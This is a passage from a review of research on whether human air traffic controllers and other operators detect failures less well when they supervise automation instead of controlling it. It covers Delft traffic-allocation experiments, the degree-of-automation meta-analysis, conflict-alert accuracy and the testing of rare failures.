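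It is better to start with few mixed conflicts, in which the software handles one aircraft and the controller handles the other. The latest experiment, in de Rooij's 2025 thesis, compared two ways of choosing flights that each gave the software about half the traffic. The flow-based rule automated aircraft that had to change altitude by less than 5,000 feet, and arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. The interaction-based rule first simulated every aircraft's planned path. If two aircraft seemed likely to come within about 10 miles of each other, both went to the software or both to the controller.

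Fourteen Maastricht controllers with 6 to 33 years of experience worked the same 25 minutes of traffic under both rules, with seven starting on each. They could not change the allocation or take over an automated aircraft. When an automated aircraft was in conflict with a human-controlled one, the controller had to resolve it by moving the human-controlled aircraft. The software pointed out these conflicts up to eight minutes ahead if it had detected them.

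Controllers had a tool that predicts how close two aircraft will come, and the researchers recorded which pairs they checked with it. Each controller checked about 18 pairs in the first 20 minutes under both rules. With the interaction-based rule, they checked significantly fewer mixed pairs and more pairs of their own aircraft. Every controller whose count changed checked more of their own pairs, so the effect size for that increase had its maximum value. Eye tracking showed that controllers looked mostly where their own traffic was dense, and that the separation between the two groups was clearer under the interaction-based rule. Both results concern where controllers directed their attention and don't show that they found conflicts sooner or missed fewer.

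The short-term conflict alert comes closer to measuring detection. It sounds when two aircraft are within two minutes of losing separation, by which time a controller should normally have acted. It sounded eight times under the flow-based rule, for eight different controllers, and never under the interaction-based rule. If the rule made no difference, the chance that all eight controllers would have their alerts under the same rule would be less than 1 percent.

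The eight alerts were mainly caused by the same stretch of traffic, so they were not independent failures. The software brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than a local agreement between control centres requires, into the path of a westbound aircraft under human control. De Rooij notes that this conflict would not happen in current operations. Under the interaction-based rule, the controllers handled those arrivals themselves and brought them down earlier, so there was less to detect.

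Some of the eight may also have seen the problem and waited. Controllers said they would have liked to tell the software to begin a descent, and they disliked having to move their own aircraft when an earlier descent by the other aircraft would have been easier. A controller who expects the software to start a descent at any moment has a reason to hold off, as with a pilot in free flight. The display did not show when the software would start a descent, although controllers in the first Delft experiment had already asked for this information.

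The measured effect on workload was small and doubtful. Ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when controllers had 63 percent of the aircraft under the flow-based rule and 46 percent under the interaction-based rule. More controllers preferred the interaction-based rule, but they were choosing between two kinds of automation. Neither Delft experiment included a run in which controllers handled all the aircraft, so it remains unknown whether sharing traffic with software makes people better or worse at finding conflicts than ordinary active control. The most useful experiment would compare how early controllers detect conflicts among their own aircraft with and without automated traffic around them. If they detect conflicts earlier when they have fewer aircraft to control, that gain could be weighed against any mixed conflicts they miss.

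### Attempts to keep the monitor engaged

Controllers can be kept involved by dividing the aircraft, or by leaving the software in charge of separation but giving the person something to do. Pop, Stearman, Kazi and Durso (2012) took the second approach in *Using Engagement to Negate Vigilance Decrements in the NextGen Environment*. As the title indicates, they argue that engagement can counter the vigilance decrement in the highly automated system planned for the United States. This decline over a watch is a narrower problem than the difference between monitoring and active control, because a person whose detection stays level through an hour of monitoring may still detect conflicts less well than an active controller throughout.

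The European project MINIMA tried to involve controllers more only when they needed it. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019) estimated controllers' vigilance from the brain's electrical activity and from eye movements. When vigilance fell, the system changed the level of automation to involve the controller more. Fourteen professional controllers worked one scenario with the adaptive system on and another with it off. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that vigilance declined during long periods of high automation and that the adaptive system counteracted the decline.

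A better vigilance score is encouraging, but it partly results from the method. The system used the score to decide when to give people more to do, and having more to do changes brain activity and eye movements whether or not it improves the search for conflicts. A controller busy with a returned task could score as alert while overlooking two converging aircraft elsewhere in the sector. To test whether the adaptive system improves detection, an experimenter would have the software miss a conflict late in the run, when the controller has no other reason to look at that pair, and compare how many people find it with and without the system. As with the detection aids, only the first miss each controller encounters would be a fair test, so the experiment would need many more than 14 controllers.

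No trial with professional controllers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how well they detect conflicts, or how quickly they take over, when a machine-learning tool resolves the traffic. Researchers have built such tools, but de Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the rules did not yet permit them in tactical air traffic control. The software in their own experiments followed simple fixed rules, partly so that controllers could predict it. Results from rule-based software may not apply to machine-learning tools, because a controller who can't predict what a tool will do has more reason to watch it but is less likely to notice its errors.

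## Pooled studies and other workplaces

The late reports in Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 experiment came from one simulator and at most 18 people. They would be stronger evidence if people in other jobs also became worse at catching problems as machines took over more of their work. Some psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation ("DOA") improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when the automation fails, because people have lost awareness of the situation.

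### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues, which statistically pooled 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Software can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The researchers ranked a system as more automated if it did more of one of these jobs or also took over a later one, and they ranked manual work lowest. For example, an aid that points out conflicts ranks above no aid, software that also recommends a clearance ranks higher, and software that sends the clearance automatically, as NASA's did, ranks highest.

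The researchers then ranked the conditions within each experiment by performance, workload or awareness, and treated conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1 for perfect agreement to −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly worse after the most automated system fails than after either of the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs then run against the ranking by automation and one is tied, so

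tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

The averages in the table show how consistent the effects were but don't measure their size, because with only two conditions, any significant difference gives +1 or −1. A delay of five seconds could count as much as one of two minutes.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation | Published probability (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
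| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The improvement in routine performance is the best established of these results. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns showed a loss with more automation. The awareness result is only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test. The workload result is weaker than it looks, because the published t value of −1.28 from 12 experiments gives a probability of about 0.11, not 0.056.

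In the meta-analysis, the harm seemed to grow sharply once software chose actions instead of only analysing information. This bears directly on free flight, where the monitor also no longer chooses actions. Among the six experiments in which software chose actions, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured it, with values of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same research group. The researchers attributed the result to the generation effect, which is plausible, but two experiments are a weak basis for deciding which functions to automate.

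The pooled experiments also address a slightly different question from the 2001 study, which took clearances away from controllers without adding any automation. The pool includes Metzger and Parasuraman's later experiments with a detection aid, which have a tau of zero on every measure. Controllers had found one of the conflicts less often with the aid than without it, but the difference was evidently not significant. Students took part in most of the other experiments, so the pool provides little evidence about experienced professionals.

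### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. More automation did not lower the crews' workload or make them worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

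In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) described four studies that had led to their disillusionment with such modelling. In a published response to David Kaber, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are "essentially unpredictable", so researchers should draw design principles from studies of the complex systems themselves.

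Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns software that stops or suggests a wrong step. The study's software helped operators carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve failed to close. More capable software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

This objection is fair, but the stuck valve is still relevant to air traffic control. The monitors in the 2001 experiment also had to find a problem in the system they were watching, not in software that was helping them. In that respect, the nuclear study resembles the air traffic experiment more closely than a test with broken software would.

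Wickens and colleagues also criticized the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the measure may have captured general knowledge of the plant. The crews' ratings of their own performance problems from being out of the loop followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine work and failures.

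The small number of crews is an even greater problem for the claim that automation did no harm. Eight crews worked in each condition. With that many, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of a significant result only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, often considered a moderate effect, the chance is about 23 percent, and the experimenters would have needed about 34 crews to raise it to 80 percent. Analyzing all four conditions together could do somewhat better, but every scenario included a stuck valve, so crews had reason to expect one after the first, which made a difference between conditions harder to detect.

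The study could probably have detected a very large decline in how well crews handled the failure, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. It did detect a rise in awareness, which low power does not explain, but that result depends on whether the questionnaire measured awareness.

### The accuracy of conflict alerts

An alert could make up for a supervisor's slower detection if it is accurate enough. To find out for the FAA how accurate a conflict probe has to be, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments on imperfect automation. On average, people did better with automation than without it if the automation was right more than 65 percent of the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval for this threshold ran from 39 to 72 percent. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with automation came from two experiments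 by the same research group, so the threshold could not be estimated without those two experiments.

Only one of the 12 experiments, by Rovira and Parasuraman, involved certified air traffic controllers. An aid that found two-thirds of conflicts and gave no false alarms made almost no difference to their performance. An aid that found every conflict, but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts, moderately improved their performance.

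Rein and colleagues then calculated the accuracy of the FAA's own conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The engineers who tested it had created conflicts by shifting the times of recorded flights. They counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, and treated late alerts as misses. The table shows the best test result on each measure for traffic from the Washington centre.

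| Measure of accuracy | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicts for which the probe gave a timely alert | 91% |
| Correct decisions, including harmless pairs that it ignored | 96% |
| Correct decisions, leaving out those harmless pairs | 19% |
| Alerts that were correct | 20% |

The 65 percent threshold lies between the two figures for correct decisions, so whether the probe meets it depends on how much weight is given to correctly ignoring harmless pairs. Controllers would hardly worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, so the lack of an alert gives them no useful information. The share of alerts that were correct is easier to interpret. Improvements to the software reduced false alarms from about nine per correct alert to four.

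The FAA's simpler Conflict Alert predicts conflicts only two or three minutes ahead. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 of these alerts from working facilities, along with the voice recordings. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the alerts in en route centres and 44 percent in terminal facilities, and none of those cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67 percent of the time.

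Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of the conflict alerts were unnecessary. The range follows almost exactly from adding the alerts without a response to those that came after the controller had acted:

- En route: 62 + 0.67 × 38 = about 87 percent
- Terminal: 44 + 0.67 × 56 = about 82 percent

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) gives lower estimates of 62 and 44 percent, which match the shares of alerts that received no response. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to check 497 alerts and classified 47 percent as false. The estimates differ so much partly because a true alert can still give a controller no new information.

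Frequent false alerts did not seem to make controllers ignore true ones. In the study by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses. Controllers again often acted before the alert. But these were active controllers, who may already have been dealing with the conflict. For a passive monitor, the alert could be the first sign of a conflict, so its accuracy would matter more.

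### From the free-flight monitor to the supervisor of automation

Supervising automation differs from the monitoring task in the 2001 experiment, and each difference could widen or narrow the gap between monitoring and active control.

Those monitors watched for conflicts between aircraft flown by pilots, while a supervisor watches for software's mistakes. No experiment has compared the two tasks using the same traffic. A pilot can answer a question over the radio, which makes some problems easier to understand. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, as the Delft software did when it brought Amsterdam arrivals down late, so a supervisor may learn where to look. There is no good evidence on whether replacing pilots with software makes the deficit larger or smaller.

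Trust in the automation is a better reason to expect a larger deficit, since people in the engine-monitoring experiments by Parasuraman's group caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. The results from working facilities are only partly reassuring, because they concern distrust of an alert that is often wrong, whereas someone supervising reliable software risks trusting it too much.

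Alerts should reduce the deficit for the failures they cover. The participants who monitored in the 2001 study had no detection aid, whereas most supervisors have some kind of warning. An alert two minutes before a loss of separation also limits how late a supervisor can notice the conflict. However, the alert helps only if it does not depend on the same faulty information as the software it checks.

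False alerts can also have drawbacks that response times don't measure. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, surveyed 26 controllers who had experienced false short-term conflict alerts. Nineteen reported a higher workload and ten reported less situation awareness, though these are the controllers' own impressions.

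Authority to intervene probably also reduces the deficit, since controllers who could take over from pilots in the FAA and NASA experiment tended to do so early. Nobody has isolated the effect of authority on detection, though, and drivers can become inattentive even when they have the authority to intervene.

Drivers can brake at any time, but *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, reports that those who do other things while using either kind of automation have worse situation awareness than manual drivers. Adaptive cruise control only adjusts the car's speed, so the driver still has to attend to the road, while a highly automated car leaves the driver freer to look elsewhere. The evidence on partial automation is less consistent. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior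 and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found many more glances away from the road, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Practice could reduce or increase the deficit. People who monitor every day might learn to search better than the 2001 controllers, who were new to monitoring. But supervisors who have never done the manual job would lack the benefit that Kessel and Wickens's students carried over from controlling to monitoring. The experienced nuclear crews showed no loss in handling the failure, but eight crews are too few to establish that experience protected them. It remains unknown whether the gain from more monitoring practice would outweigh the loss from less manual practice.

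A long watch would probably increase the deficit. In Thackray and Touchstone's two-hour study, monitors' performance declined, though there was no active group for comparison. Supervisors are also freer to take up other tasks during a long quiet period, and the driving results suggest that those tasks weaken awareness.

The time available mainly changes how much harm a delay does. Being two minutes late may matter little in a plant where a fault takes an hour to become dangerous. When a driver has only ten seconds to react, a two-minute delay isn't possible. The delay in seconds found in one job therefore can't be applied to another, and a task's faster pace alone is no reason to expect a larger or smaller deficit.

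Alert designers also have to consider that a shorter look-ahead can prevent unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond to necessary ones. According to the FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*, the agency ran an eight-week simulation of shorter look-ahead times for terminal controllers because it had no hard data on which to base the change. A look-ahead time that suits active controllers, who have often acted before the alert, may be too short for a supervisor who depends on the alert.

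### When failures are rare

Eight scripted conflicts in a 30-minute run amount to one every 3.75 minutes, so an experimenter can observe ten in less than 40 minutes. If an automated system fails once every 500 hours, its supervisor waits 8,000 times as long between failures.

If failures occur at random and at a constant average rate, seeing ten of them takes an average of ten times the mean interval between failures. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least ten requires about 15.7 times that interval.

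| Average interval between failures | Expected hours for ten failures | Hours for a 95% chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 1,570 |
| 500 hours | 5,000 | 7,850 |
| 1,000 hours | 10,000 | 15,700 |

At one failure every 500 hours, a single simulator running eight hours a day would need 625 days on average to produce ten failures. Ten failures would still give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If supervisors caught seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 35 to 93 percent.

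Real events can be even rarer. In the study by Diack and colleagues, experts classified 313 short-term conflict alerts as false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* reports a total of 315 alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, which leaves at most two genuine ones. If the system ran around the clock, that is at most about one every 4,000 hours. Conflicts were probably more frequent, because controllers would have resolved many before an alert.

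Experimenters can save time by making failures more frequent, but this also changes how people look for them. The vigilance studies Gawron reviewed and the engine-monitoring experiments both suggest that people catch a smaller share of events when events are rarer. Neither covers a difference in frequency close to 8,000-fold, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

Supervisors can miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even if they stay alert. Suppose something odd on the display is 100 times as likely when the software has failed as when it is working. If the software has failed in one of every ten situations the supervisor checks, a failure is about 92 percent likely when this sign appears. If it has failed in only one of every 10,000, a failure is about 1 percent likely. A sensible supervisor who would investigate the sign when failures are common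 may well dismiss it when they are this rare.

A practical compromise is to test many people once each. If 50 supervisors each worked for ten hours and met a single failure near the end, 500 hours of testing would produce 50 first failures, each after a long period of reliable operation. The failures would still be 50 times as frequent as in the 500-hour example, but 160 times less frequent than the scripted conflicts. A second group would have to do the work manually and face the same events. This would double the testing time but show how much of the loss came from supervising.
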